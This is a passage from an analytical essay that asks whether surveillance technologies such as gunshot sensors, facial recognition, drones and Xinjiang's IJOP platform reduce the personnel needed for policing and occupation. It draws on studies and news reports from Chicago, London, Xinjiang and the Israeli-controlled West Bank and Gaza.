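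All three groups with forecasts used the same software, so the forecasts alone can't explain the difference. The marked car probably worked best because potential thieves could see it. Police used the software to decide where to send the car, but they still needed officers to drive it.

### Gunshot sensors in Chicago

ShotSpotter detects gunfire using a network of microphones on streetlights and buildings. Software picks out sounds that might be shots and calculates their position from when they reach different microphones. A company employee checks the recording, and police dispatchers then send officers to the spot.

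The sensors report gunfire, which residents otherwise do for free by calling the police. But residents miss or ignore most shootings, and by one estimate they report only 12% of gunfire. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024) found that the sensors in Chicago generated about 70 dispatches a day and doubled the number of gunfire reports that officers had to rush to. On average, about three officers went to each alert and spent around 20 minutes on the required search for victims, evidence and witnesses within 25 metres. This took about 75 officer-hours a day, or more than nine eight-hour shifts, not counting driving time.

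Chicago installed the sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts at different times in 2017 and 2018. This let Topper and Ferrazares compare changes in emergency response between districts with and without sensors. The table shows the effects on the most urgent calls from the public, not on the gunshot alerts.

| Urgent calls | Average | Effect of the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a dispatcher finds a free officer | About 5 minutes | 22% longer |
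| Time until an officer arrives | About 13 minutes | 13% longer |
| Chance of an arrest | 3% | 9% lower, or about 2.7% |

The 75 hours comes to about six hours per district a day, less than 3% of officers' time even on the day and in the district with the fewest officers. It can still cause these delays because the alerts tend to come when other people need the police too, and each one occupies several officers at once. If only three officers are free, one alert can leave nobody for the next caller. The delays were longer on days with fewer officers and at hours with more alerts, which fits this explanation. Chicago also introduced body cameras and new data centres around the same time, but allowing for these made little difference to the results.

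Chicago switched the sensors off in September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that police then reached the most urgent calls 4.2 minutes sooner in areas that had had sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere. The difference is roughly two minutes, close to the delay Topper and Ferrazares had found.

SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, disputes this analysis in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*. It objects that areas with sensors had far more gunfire than areas without them, so the two are not comparable. This is a reasonable objection to the study of the shutdown. It is weaker against the earlier study, which compared each district with itself over time, although some of that study's comparison districts were also much less violent.

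*The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology* reports that gunshot-related calls also rose sharply in Detroit, more than quadrupling, but the time police spent travelling to calls didn't change significantly. However, travel time leaves out the wait for a free officer, which made up about half of the delay in Chicago. Other urgent calls in Detroit fell by 10.4%, which may have freed some officers.

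The extra work might be worthwhile if it prevented shootings or helped catch the people responsible. Violent crime fell by 6.5% in Detroit, though the statistical evidence is weak, and police did not solve a larger share of cases. Piza found that sensors in Chicago and Kansas City brought officers to shootings sooner but did not reduce gun violence or help solve more cases, according to Northeastern University. VerBruggen (2025), who is more favourable to the technology, still advises police departments to check, before buying it, that they have enough staff to respond.

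### Facial recognition in London

Live facial recognition checks passers-by against more faces than any officer could remember. Cameras scan their faces, and software compares them with a watchlist. The watchlist for one morning in Walthamstow, in north-east London, had 16,000 names, according to the BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*. When the software finds a likely match, it alerts officers nearby, who compare the pictures and decide whether to stop the person.

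London's Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition 231 times in 2025. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) reports that this led to 1,130 arrests and another 925 stops after which police took no further action, an average of about five arrests and four other stops per deployment. Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, wants the police to stop using the technology.

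Few of the stops that led to no further action can have happened because the software mistook one person for another. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the police counted ten false alerts in the year to September 2025. But watchlists also include people such as sex offenders who have to obey court orders, and officers may stop them only to check that they are doing so. In January 2025 one of these checks found a registered sex offender with a six-year-old girl whose mother did not know about his record. But the checks also add work that officers would probably not have done that day without the cameras.

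The police refuse to publish how many officers a live facial recognition deployment takes. The Metropolitan Police told one applicant that releasing the numbers would harm its operations. But the officer time per arrest can be roughly estimated for a trial in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026. *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations. At that rate, each arrest would have taken just under six officer-hours with ten officers on duty, or nearly 12 with 20. Taking the suspects to a police station and processing them would add more.

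Whether this saves labor depends on what the officers would otherwise have done. The police argue that finding wanted people by other means takes much more of their time (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). That is plausible when officers are already going from address to address looking for a suspect. But one woman arrested in Croydon had been at large for more than 20 years, and the police had probably stopped spending much time on her. Finding her was useful, but it gave them another case to deal with.

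In Croydon the police mounted the cameras on street furniture and monitored the video remotely, which freed specialist vans for use elsewhere, but they still switched the cameras on only when officers were nearby. The force says that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with a year earlier. If the cameras caused the fall, they may have saved a good deal of work, but the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without them.

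London's police are expanding their use of facial recognition while short of money. In 2025 the commissioner warned that the force could lose about 1,700 officers and other staff by the end of the year. By autumn 2026 it planned permanent cameras on Oxford Street, and 100 officers were testing handheld facial recognition, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group that opposes the technology. The handheld version may save more labor per use, because an officer who is already talking to someone might avoid a trip to the station to identify them.

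Police chiefs in England and Wales have asked for £220 million a year for technology, including facial recognition, which they say could free 41,000 hours of police time a day, or about 5,100 eight-hour shifts. This is a forecast by the people requesting the money. Biometric Update's *UK police ask for more funds as it expands facial recognition use* reports that officers could spend the time on crime prevention, which would move them to other work rather than replace them.

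Identifying people is one of the main tasks of an occupation, and with facial recognition and enough cameras, a small staff could search for thousands of suspected resistance members at once. The occupier would still need people to make arrests. But unlike an ordinary police force, which is also supposed to deal with shoplifters and burglars, it could send its few arrest teams only after people who threatened its rule.

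### Closing a call without a visit

Machines reduce the work of responding to incidents if they prevent them or let police deal with them from a distance. The 51% fall in car-park crime is the strongest measured example of prevention. A car park that used to have 100 crimes a year would have 49, so police would have about half as many reports to take and cases to investigate. Monitoring the cameras would use some of the labour saved.

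Software can also shorten investigations. British police routinely use it to compare pictures of suspects with photographs taken at earlier arrests, which would take a detective far longer by hand. French police have been using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). Someone still has to confirm the match and make the arrest, but the police need fewer people to identify a suspect.

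Drones could make some police visits unnecessary. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports that police in Normal, Illinois, are testing drones that fly to selected emergency calls, and that London's police plan to use more drones. A drone sent ahead of a patrol car can show the dispatcher what is happening. If a reported fight has broken up and nobody is hurt, the dispatcher can cancel the car.

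The time saved depends on how often drone video lets dispatchers cancel a patrol car and how much staff time the drones need. Suppose drones fly to 100 calls, each of which would otherwise take two officers half an hour. If the video lets dispatchers cancel the car for 20 calls, the police save 20 officer-hours. But if each flight takes 15 minutes of a pilot's time, the pilots work 25 hours and the department is five hours worse off. If one pilot could supervise three drones at once, the pilots' time would fall to about eight hours and the department would save about 12, minus the time technicians spend on the drones.

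Gunshot alerts might be good calls for drones to attend first, since Chicago police sent about three officers to each one. A drone could look for a victim or a gunman before the officers set out, but it couldn't pick up shell casings or ask the neighbours what they saw.

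## Did surveillance replace police in Xinjiang?

From 2016 the Chinese government built one of the world's most intrusive surveillance systems in Xinjiang, and it advertised police jobs there on a scale unprecedented in any Chinese region. In the first years the system added to the work of the police. Across China, police departments hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, so surveillance may save labor later. Outsiders can't tell whether it has in Xinjiang, because the region does not publish its police numbers.

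Xinjiang, in China's far north-west, has about 24 million people, including roughly 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. China already ran the region's courts, schools and payroll, so this was not a conquest. But the state set out to watch and search an entire population whose loyalty it doubted, and surveillance technology should help with that more than with any other part of an occupation.

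### Stations, checkpoints and phone searches

In July 2009, riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, overwhelmed the local police, and Beijing flew in nearly 30,000 paramilitary troops and special police from 31 cities. Zenz (2018), in testimony to a US congressional committee, described how the region then built up its own forces. The largest expansion began in August 2016, when Chen Quanguo became Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary. He brought a method he had used in Tibet, a dense network of small "convenience police stations". These stood 300 to 500 metres apart in the centres of Urumqi and Kashgar.

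Police from these stations patrolled the streets, checked identity cards and searched phones. Checkpoints on roads and at mall entrances scanned cards and faces. According to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), some checkpoints also had "data doors", which secretly collected identifying numbers from the phones of everyone who walked through. The authorities took DNA samples, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65. They also held as many as a million people in political education camps.

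Checkpoint machines could identify a person, but staff had to stop the person. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how, in the summer of 2019, Vera Zhou, a student at an American university, put her card on a mall scanner and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded, and the guards who ran the equipment pulled her aside.

Phone searches worked in a similar way. *Preventative Policing as Community Detention in Northwest China* describes a Kazakh woman whom police detained in Urumqi in 2017. A scan of her phone showed that she had been in touch with a Uyghur woman in Kazakhstan. The interrogators wanted to catch people returning from abroad, and the detainee, eager to please them, called the Uyghur woman herself.

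### From an electricity meter to an official's visit

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combines data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, parcel deliveries and home visits, then flags people for investigation. Officials receive its alerts through a phone app. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and had a German security company reverse engineer it. Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, so it doesn't know exactly what triggers each alert.

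Unusual electricity use is one of the things the platform flags. Officials record a household's meter number during home visits, and a missing number is itself one of 36 reasons for the authorities to give someone special attention. The platform draws on a database of electricity consumption, and if a household uses more than the system classifies as normal, it sends an official an alert with the dates and meter readings.

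The official then has to find out why. The app offers a short list of explanations: the household has bought new appliances, is renovating, farms for a living, or owns tools with no reasonable domestic use. The official can also record that there is no explanation, which marks the person as suspicious. The official then decides whether the police should investigate in depth. An investigation could end in detention, since the authorities used the platform's lists of flagged people to decide whom to hold. A leaked list of detainees later gave more evidence of this, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020).

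In this case, software searched millions of electricity bills that someone would otherwise have had to read. But without the software, the state would probably never have sent anyone to ask about that household's bill, so the flag also created a visit, much as gunshot sensors created extra dispatches in Chicago. The platform's other flags were just as broad. They led officials to investigate why a car's owner was not the person buying its petrol, why a phone had dropped off the network, or why someone's relative had a new phone number.

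Keeping up with the platform exhausted officials. One said that colleagues' eyes were red with tiredness. Human Rights Watch doubted in 2019 that the authorities could sustain so many labor-intensive investigations, though it expected them to automate some of the data collection. Most of the platform's rules seemed to be simple conditions, such as a mismatch between a vehicle's driver and its owner, rather than sophisticated predictions. AI systems could now presumably phone a household and ask about its electricity bill, but an official who visits can also check the household's explanation, such as a new refrigerator.

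The platform did save work in two other ways. It scored officials on the tasks they completed and logged where they were when they submitted information, so a few supervisors could keep track of many subordinates. It also restricted people's movements without a guard for each of them. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm at a mall after his release from a detention centre, and the police advised him to avoid public places. After he set off another alarm at a checkpoint, he stayed home for weeks because he was afraid of ending up at the police station again.

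### Counting the police

In Chen's first 12 months, Xinjiang advertised 100,680 security posts, about 13 times the annual average for 2009 to 2015. About 86% of the new recruits were assistant police, who have less training and status than regular officers. Most of them were meant to staff the new stations and checkpoints. Estimates of the number of stations range from 7,300 in Zenz's testimony to 7,500 in an article for the Jamestown Foundation. With about 12 assistants each, 7,300 stations would need 87,600 people, which is close to 86% of the advertised posts. Twelve assistants working in shifts could keep about three on duty day and night.

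Urumqi used far more people on the ground than it did to watch its cameras. By 2016 the city had more than 160,000 cameras and about 1,000 staff to monitor them around the clock. If a quarter of the staff were on duty at a time, each would have had about 640 cameras to watch. The city had also divided its neighbourhoods into 6,281 small zones, and an estimated 86,000 police, assistants and volunteers helped to manage them, or about 14 per zone.

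Zenz estimates that Xinjiang had about 113,000 police of all kinds in 2017, or 4.8 per 1,000 residents, more than twice the national rate. He assumes the police filled three-quarters of the posts they advertised. If they had filled all of them, the rate would be about 6 per 1,000. Neither figure includes the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. The BBC reported in 2013 that the force had 70,000 members in Xinjiang, and anecdotal accounts put the number at 200,000.

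East Germany is the usual comparison, because the Stasi, its secret police, watched the population very closely without any of this technology. The table uses Zenz's figures for the East German police and interior troops. The figure of 91,000 full-time Stasi officers comes from *The Sentinel State* (2024), The Diplomat's interview with the political scientist Minxin Pei.

| Forces counted | People | Per 1,000 residents |
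|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang, 2017: police | 113,000 | 4.8 |
| Xinjiang: police and paramilitaries, low estimate | 183,000 | 7.7 |
| Xinjiang: police and paramilitaries, high estimate | 313,000 | 13.2 |
| East Germany, 1989: regular police | 73,000 | 4.5 |
| East Germany: police and interior troops | 95,500 | 5.9 |
| East Germany: police, troops and Stasi | 186,500 | 11.6 |

Zenz warns against a direct comparison with the Stasi, partly because China keeps the size of its Ministry of State Security secret. Neither country's total includes informants. Even so, Xinjiang clearly did not manage with far fewer people than East Germany. It seems to have collected much more information and detained a far larger share of the population with a similar number of people.

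The police were only part of the workforce. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government agencies and state companies to visit households regularly, and from late 2016 officials also had to stay in Turkic Muslims' homes. They questioned residents and entered the answers into the app. There was one official for every 65 Turkic Muslims. If all 200,000 served at once, they would add 8.5 people per 1,000 residents, bringing the total with police and paramilitaries to between 16 and 22. American planners treat 20 per 1,000 as a minimum for counterinsurgency. Their ratio does not include civilian officials, but in Xinjiang these officials did work that an occupying army would give to patrols.

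Xinjiang may have hired more police than surveillance alone required, partly to give Uyghurs jobs. Zenz and Leibold (2019), in *Securitizing Xinjiang*, point out that assistant police jobs paid well and required little education, and that employing Uyghurs was a way to keep them from causing trouble. In three recruitment drives in Kashgar prefecture, 83% of the recruits were Uyghurs.

The recruits also could not easily leave. Zenz cites several accounts of superiors threatening minority police with the camps if they tried to resign. The labor barrier depends partly on reluctant helpers deserting or sabotaging their work. Xinjiang's government got a great deal of work out of people from the population it was repressing, using good wages, threats and software that recorded whether they had done their tasks. But it could make those threats because it already had loyal officials and police to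 carry them out.

### Pei's case for people over devices

In *The Sentinel State*, Pei (2023) argues that surveillance across China is above all labor-intensive. In an interview with Cheung (2024), he attributes the Communist Party's control more to its people than to facial recognition and location tracking. Cameras have blind spots, and someone still has to check that a person on a watchlist is where he is supposed to be. The party has members, officials and informants almost everywhere who can do this alongside their ordinary jobs.

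This helps explain why China has so few full-time political police. Pei estimates that the Ministry of Public Security's domestic security branch has about 100,000 agents. At the Stasi's ratio, China would need 8.4 million. Technology may account for some of the difference, but Pei also points to about 2 million uniformed police and to tactics that concentrate on priority people and places. Much of the work that Stasi officers did full-time seems to fall to Chinese police and residents who mainly do other things, so counting only the secret police greatly understates the labor involved.

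The hiring in Xinjiang fits Pei's argument well. Zenz also concluded that official praise for digital policing overstated what it could do, because the authorities still relied on large numbers of low-ranking staff to watch camera feeds, patrol and scan phones. But this evidence comes from a government with plenty of people to hire. It doesn't show how well the same machines would have worked for a government with few, or how many people they would need once they were running smoothly.

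### Facial recognition and police hiring

The strongest evidence that surveillance can replace police comes from China as a whole. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined reports of more than 9,000 protests and other episodes of unrest with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019, and found that local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. A year after these purchases, police hiring was significantly lower, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. This is what one would expect if software took over some of the watching that patrol officers used to do, but analysts were needed to handle the results.

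The purchases also seem to have helped suppress unrest. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much unrest rose in weather that makes protests more likely, and compared this rise across places with different amounts of facial recognition. A one-standard-deviation increase in police facial recognition, a typical difference between places, reduced the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter. An equivalent increase in facial recognition and cameras together halved the effect, but cameras alone did not reduce it.

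Better local government does not seem to explain the result, because AI that schools, hospitals and other agencies bought had no such effect. Differences in police hiring do not seem to explain it either, since accounting for them left the estimate almost unchanged. Police forces with more facial recognition therefore seem to have faced less unrest, and not because they hired more officers.

The evidence on staffing is weaker than the evidence on unrest. A department can hire fewer people and still grow if even fewer leave. It might also hire less because it has spent its money on software. The hiring data probably omit most assistant police. The data show an average of 59 recruits a year in each of the 344 prefectures, the administrative areas below a province, or about 20,000 a year for all of China. Xinjiang alone advertised five times as many posts in Chen's first year. Some departments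 may have hired fewer regular officers and more assistants, which would save money without reducing the total number of police.

The study is also a poor guide to Xinjiang. Its main analysis leaves out purchases by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of Xinjiang's police contracts for facial recognition. Most of the places studied were ordinary Chinese cities, where police were trying to prevent occasional protests rather than search every household.

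### After the mass detentions

Journalists who visited Xinjiang in the early 2020s described fewer checkpoints and less visible security than in 2017. Machines may have replaced some of the police, since cameras and data doors that identify people as they walk past would save officers from stopping everyone to check their cards. Detention may explain more of the change. By 2019 the state had locked up perhaps one in 13 of the region's Turkic Muslims, and the rest knew that an app on a phone could be enough to send someone to a camp. The authorities may also have moved police from the street to prisons and offices, or hidden them from visitors.

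A fall in the number of checkpoints is not enough to show which explanation is right. Police job advertisements would be better evidence, but even a collapse in recruitment would not prove that the force had shrunk. If about 3% of Xinjiang's police leave each year, as Zenz assumes, a force of 113,000 would need only about 3,400 recruits a year to stay the same size. Advertisements could therefore fall by more than 95% from their peak without any reduction in the number of police.

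Detention also takes labor. If a million detainees needed one guard, cook or instructor for every ten, the camps would employ 100,000 people, nearly as many as Zenz's estimate for the whole police force. Releasing detainees could free many of those staff, but transferring detainees to ordinary prisons would mostly shift the work to prison staff. SBS News' *Satellite imagery reveals 'one of the largest detention campaigns since WWII'* (2026) reports that the camps have changed over time, but satellite images can't show how many people work inside them.

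The newest research describes surveillance equipment in more detail than the police workforce. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the American research organisation C4ADS, traced surveillance purchases in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Police bureaus are the main buyers, and are buying AI that identifies people by their faces and other physical features. The study draws on more than 300,000 government and company procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). These records show what the police bought, but not whether new cameras allowed them to close checkpoints.

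Researchers rely on such traces because the government tightly controls information about the region. Leaks have sometimes provided more information. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz 2022) uses a large cache of classified documents from internal police networks to study security inside the camps. But none of these sources provides a staffing count for recent years. The repression has not ended. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) describes a decade of severe abuses that amount to crimes against humanity.

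Technology plausibly now helps the state keep control of Xinjiang with fewer people than it needed in 2017. Alim stayed at home because an alarm might go off, and an alarm takes much less labor than a guard. But he feared the alarm because he had already spent weeks in detention, and because police came when it sounded. Even if surveillance later reduced the number of police, the state first had to find around 100,000 recruits, as well as the officials who went from house to house.

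## Has surveillance reduced the soldiers Israel needs in the West Bank and Gaza?

Israel has roughly twice as many battalions in the West Bank as it had before October 2023, even though the army had spent the previous few years adding face-recognition cameras and phone apps there. Israel might have needed even more soldiers without this surveillance, but much of the increase seems to have gone into work that cameras can't do, such as occupying refugee camps and guarding settlements. Israel relied on sensors and intelligence to contain Gaza from outside until the attack of 7 October, and it now keeps two divisions inside.

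Israel captured the West Bank in 1967. About 3.4 million Palestinians live there, including those in East Jerusalem. The Palestinian Authority, a self-governing body with its own police, runs many of the towns. Israeli newspapers regularly report how many battalions the army has in the West Bank, so outsiders can check whether troop numbers fell as surveillance grew. This is harder in Xinjiang, where China keeps its police numbers secret.

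### Wolf Pack, Blue Wolf and Red Wolf

*Algorithmic State Violence* (Goodfriend, 2023) reports that Wolf Pack, a military database of Palestinians, contains biographical details and rates each person red, yellow or green as a security risk. Soldiers on patrol photograph faces with a smartphone app, Blue Wolf, which looks for a match in the database and shows the person's colour. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes a newer system, Red Wolf, which scans faces at checkpoints in the West Bank city of Hebron. One of these checkpoints has at least 24 cameras on the outside. In East Jerusalem, the police run a separate camera network, Mabat 2000, which can pick out protesters in the Old City.

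Soldiers had to fill the database before the software could recognise anyone. In WNYC Studios' *Israeli Military Surveillance Program Targets And Monitors Palestinians Using Facial Recognition Technology*, a Washington Post reporter who investigated the Blue Wolf app said the army gave patrols smartphones and told them to photograph as many Palestinians as possible, including children and the elderly. The app ranked units by the number of pictures they took. By 2022 soldiers had to enter 50 people per shift and stay on duty until they had done so, according to The New Arab's *Israeli soldiers told to add 50 Palestinians per shift*. If each entry took three minutes, the quota would have taken two and a half hours. Not all of this was extra work, because stopping people also made the patrols' presence felt, which commanders wanted.

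Most of these details come from former soldiers, many of whom spoke to Breaking the Silence, a veterans' group critical of the occupation. The army calls the system another step in the fight against terrorism but says little else about it, Levy (2021) reports in *Israel expands use of facial recognition tools in West Bank*.

Once a person is in the database, identifying them again takes much less work. Soldiers in Hebron have been training Red Wolf to recognise faces without human help, according to Amnesty International (2023). If that succeeds, a checkpoint might need fewer people to compare faces with records, though it would still need someone to deal with anyone without permission to pass.

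### The case for fewer boots on the ground

Goodfriend interviewed Dany Tirza, a retired general who planned the route of Israel's West Bank barrier and now sells face-recognition technology. Tirza said that during and after the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005, the army suspected all young single men, especially those from refugee camps. Soldiers stopped, searched and detained many of these men but missed attackers who did not fit the profile. Face recognition was meant "to find the right people, and leave everyone else alone".

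This could save a lot of labor. Suppose 1,000 people pass through a checkpoint in a day and each search takes two minutes. Searching everyone would take about 33 hours of soldiers' time, but searching only the 20 people the software flags would take 40 minutes. Other Israeli generals have argued that drones reduce the number of soldiers on the ground, and that intercepting communications reduces the number of interrogations. Officials call the goal a "frictionless" occupation, in which soldiers and residents rarely meet.

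Critics think the technology has mainly extended the army's control. Goodfriend found that soldiers still stop people in the street and pull families out of their homes, now to photograph them. Amnesty argues that face recognition helps the army confine Palestinians to particular neighbourhoods. Both sides have something to promote, since Tirza has a product to sell and Amnesty is campaigning for a ban. Amnesty also reached soldiers only through other organisations. Faster checks could allow the army to withdraw some soldiers or to check more people in more places.

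### Battalions and checkpoints

The table's battalion counts come from several Jerusalem Post reports, including *Amid concern over terror attacks during holiday, IDF reinforces West Bank troops*. The data on roadblocks, gates and other obstacles come from surveys by the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA), *Movement and Access in the West Bank* (2023) and its 2026 edition. The figure for August 2026 comes from Bernama's *Aid Access Hampered By More Than 900 Obstacles In West Bank* (2026).

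| Period | Battalions | Obstacles to movement | Checkpoints with permanent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Operation Defensive Shield, 2002 | More than 40 | – | – |
| Before October 2023 | About 11, at times 15–20 | 645 | 77 |
| Around the start of 2026 | About 20 | 925 | 89 |
| July 2026 | 26 | – | – |
| August–September 2026 | About 24 | More than 900 | – |

Troop numbers were much lower before the war than in 2002, but Blue Wolf probably explains little of that fall, because it arrived only around 2020, 15 years after the intifada ended. The army also still sent reinforcements after Blue Wolf arrived. The Times of Israel reports that under Aviv Kohavi, who was army chief until January 2023, the army sent four extra battalions to the West Bank after the start of Ramadan one year and then added three more.

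The army does not publish the number of soldiers. If each battalion has 500, the 11 battalions before the war had about 5,500 soldiers, or 1.6 for every 1,000 Palestinians. The 24 battalions of September 2026 would have 12,000, or 3.5 per 1,000. Both ratios are far below the American planners' minimum of 20, but they exclude Israel's police and intelligence officers, armed settlers, and the Palestinian Authority's police. Surveillance may explain some of the gap, but these uncounted forces could explain much of it.

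There are also more checkpoints. The number with permanent staff rose by 16% between early 2023 and December 2025, while the number of obstacles of all kinds rose by 43%. Israeli forces set up an average of 15 temporary checkpoints a week in 2025, up from four in 2022.

Most of the new obstacles don't need permanent staff. OCHA recorded more than 120 new road gates in 2025. A locked gate keeps cars off a road without anyone standing beside it, so the army can close far more roads than it has soldiers to guard. Surveillance software has little to do with this, because a gate stops everyone, including people the army has no reason to suspect.

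In H2, the Israeli-controlled part of Hebron, the number of permanently staffed checkpoints rose from 28 in early 2023 to 34 in December 2025. Hebron should be the best place for cameras to replace soldiers, because the army has concentrated so many cameras there. If each checkpoint needs three people on duty around the clock, and it takes four people to fill each position, the 34 checkpoints need about 400 people. Since October 2023, the army has let only Palestinians registered as residents enter the most restricted part of H2, where about 7,000 Palestinians live. The cameras may make this rule easier to enforce, but the rule requires more checks.

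### What the additional soldiers do

In January 2025 the army began a large operation in the refugee camps of Jenin, Tulkarm and Nur al-Shams in the northern West Bank. ACLED, which tracks armed conflicts, reports that soldiers, border police and commandos entered with support from helicopters and drones, and that three more battalions followed. About 35,000 Palestinians lost their homes. The army then kept roughly a company of soldiers in each camp. Ynet's *IDF reports falling Palestinian terror, rising risk of West Bank flare-up* says the army intends to stay in Jenin and Tulkarm permanently, without the residents, until the Palestinian Authority rebuilds the camps as ordinary neighbourhoods.

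Palestinian attacks fell in 2025, and the army credits these soldiers. Its sources told The Jerusalem Post that maintaining stability with 20 battalions, instead of the 30 used at peak times, showed greater control. This is the closest the army comes to claiming that it needs fewer troops, and it attributes the improvement to a lasting presence in the camps rather than to cameras.

Settlements also need soldiers, and the number of settlements has doubled during the war, according to Ynet's *West Bank settlements doubled during war as IDF expands forces, builds outposts*. Armed squads of residents usually respond first to an incident and hold on until a battalion arrives. Many soldiers in the regional defence units are also settlers, whom the army called up as reservists after October 7. These residents and reservists do some of the work that regular troops would otherwise do.

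Settlers' attacks on Palestinians have become another reason to send troops. In July 2026 the army added two battalions after a shooting near the Gilad Farm settlement. The incident began when Israeli civilians entered a Palestinian area without telling the army. The Jerusalem Post reports that in August the army chief, Eyal Zamir, warned that extremist violence was out of control and brought in two elite infantry brigades, partly because some of the usual troops seemed too sympathetic to the attackers. The Wolf databases can't help soldiers identify these attackers because, according to Amnesty, they cover only Palestinians.

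In late September the army sent more battalions to the West Bank for the Jewish holidays, when it expected hundreds of thousands of Israelis to travel there. Its regional command said it had no specific warnings of attacks, which before October 2023 might have been a reason to send fewer soldiers.

Zamir also warned that moving troops to the West Bank would leave the more dangerous northern and southern borders less well defended, and that soldiers would get less leave. Unlike the United States, which can recruit more soldiers while it adds drones, Israel is taking its soldiers from places that need them, so it has a strong reason to use cameras instead wherever it can. It has sent more battalions anyway, which suggests that its present surveillance cannot do much of the additional work. The number of soldiers needed also depends on politics, since a government that wanted fewer settlements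 would have fewer places to guard.

### What patrols used to learn

An occupier has to know which residents belong to the resistance, and it usually learns this from other residents. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, argue that modern armies have become worse at this. An army that walks through villages and buys its food there talks to residents every day, so it learns much more than one that drives through in armoured vehicles and gets its supplies from a distant base. The mechanised army has trouble telling insurgents from everyone else, so it punishes the wrong people and fails to reward those who might have helped. These mistakes can drive undecided residents to the insurgents.

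Lyall and Wilson tested the argument on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003-04. States won about 80% of these wars before the First World War and about 40% afterwards. More mechanised armies were more likely to lose, even after allowing for other explanations such as foreign support for the insurgents. But armies were mechanising while nationalism was spreading through the colonies, so their effects are hard to separate completely. The data also end before smartphones were common.

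A robot patrol would be more mechanised than anything in the study. But for identifying people, phones and cameras can now largely supply what soldiers on foot used to learn. A soldier who has never been to Hebron can photograph a stranger and learn how the army rates him. One resident told Amnesty that soldiers' behaviour suddenly changes after they scan a face, "because they see all the information".

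Good intelligence can also greatly reduce the number of soldiers needed for an arrest. In October 2026 undercover soldiers arrested a man in the village of Yasid whom Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, suspected of supplying explosives to an armed cell (Ben Kimon, 2026, *IDF expands West Bank operations with counterterrorism raids as Hebron offensive continues*). They didn't have to search the whole village for him. The Shin Bet did not disclose whether it had found him through phones, informants or both, so the arrest doesn't show that machines can replace human sources.

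Much of the army's work is less precise. During the same operation, troops searched about 300 places and arrested eight wanted people, one for every 38 searches. During the campaign against Iran earlier in the year, the army carried out more than 6,600 operations in the West Bank and arrested over 550 suspects, or about one for every 12 operations, according to Ynet's *IDF steps up West Bank ops to contain terror threat*. Some of these operations had other purposes, such as finding weapons or deterring attacks, but the army would need fewer of them if it knew exactly where to look.

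Street cameras can't see weapons that people keep at home, so soldiers still have to search for them by hand. The army seized more than 1,100 rifles in one year but could not estimate how many remained, according to Ynet's *IDF scrambles to combat flood of weapons into the West Bank*. On 23 October 2026 two gunmen from Hebron killed two soldiers at a checkpoint near the city. By the next morning the army had emptied the gunmen's neighbourhood, displacing more than 3,000 people. Soldiers searched the area for over a week and found four weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel army withdraws after Hebron operation* (2026). The operation was partly retaliation, and commanders disagreed with politicians about prolonging it, so the army's lack of information about hidden weapons doesn't fully explain the operation's size.

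People who attack alone are even harder to find, because phone surveillance works best when conspirators talk to each other. Army sources said none of the deadly attacks in late 2025 had involved an armed organisation or left the usual traces of long planning. Ynet reports that field commanders now worry most about lone attackers who might be inspired by social media posts. Software can read millions of posts, but far more people write angry messages than attack anyone. If it flagged 1,000 people and ten of them were planning attacks, soldiers would have to investigate all 1,000 to find the ten.

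Foot patrols might not have found these attackers either. A worried relative or neighbour might know about them, but would have to be willing to tell the army. Forcing people to pose for photographs probably makes them less willing, so building the database may have deprived the army of some information that only residents could provide.

### Gaza, from outside and from within

Israel withdrew its settlers and soldiers from Gaza in 2005. Hamas took over two years later and ran the police, courts and schools, while Israel controlled most of the borders and watched from outside. According to *IDF advances Yellow Line deeper into Gaza, Palestinian reports say* (Ben Kimon and Halabi, 2026), Israel's defence relied on intelligence and superior technology, and the army entered only when it thought it necessary. This took few soldiers, and 767 were at the border on the morning of the October 7 attack.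 But Israel was containing Gaza rather than governing it, so the small number doesn't show that surveillance can replace an occupying force.

Since then Israel has concluded that it must hold ground inside Gaza. In October 2026 it had two divisions and about 30 outposts there. The ceasefire of October 2025 left it with roughly 53% of the territory, behind a boundary called the Yellow Line, and it has since moved the line forward. Ben Kimon and Halabi put its share at about 64% in October 2026, although The Jerusalem Post's *Israel now controls up to 70% of the Gaza Strip* gave a higher figure in July.

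Israel has taken similar buffer zones in Lebanon and Syria. To hold them all, the military has added about 40,000 reservists and 30 battalions since the start of the war and extended compulsory service to 32 months. These additions show how many more soldiers Israel thinks it needs now that it trusts warning systems less, though they cover every front, not Gaza alone.

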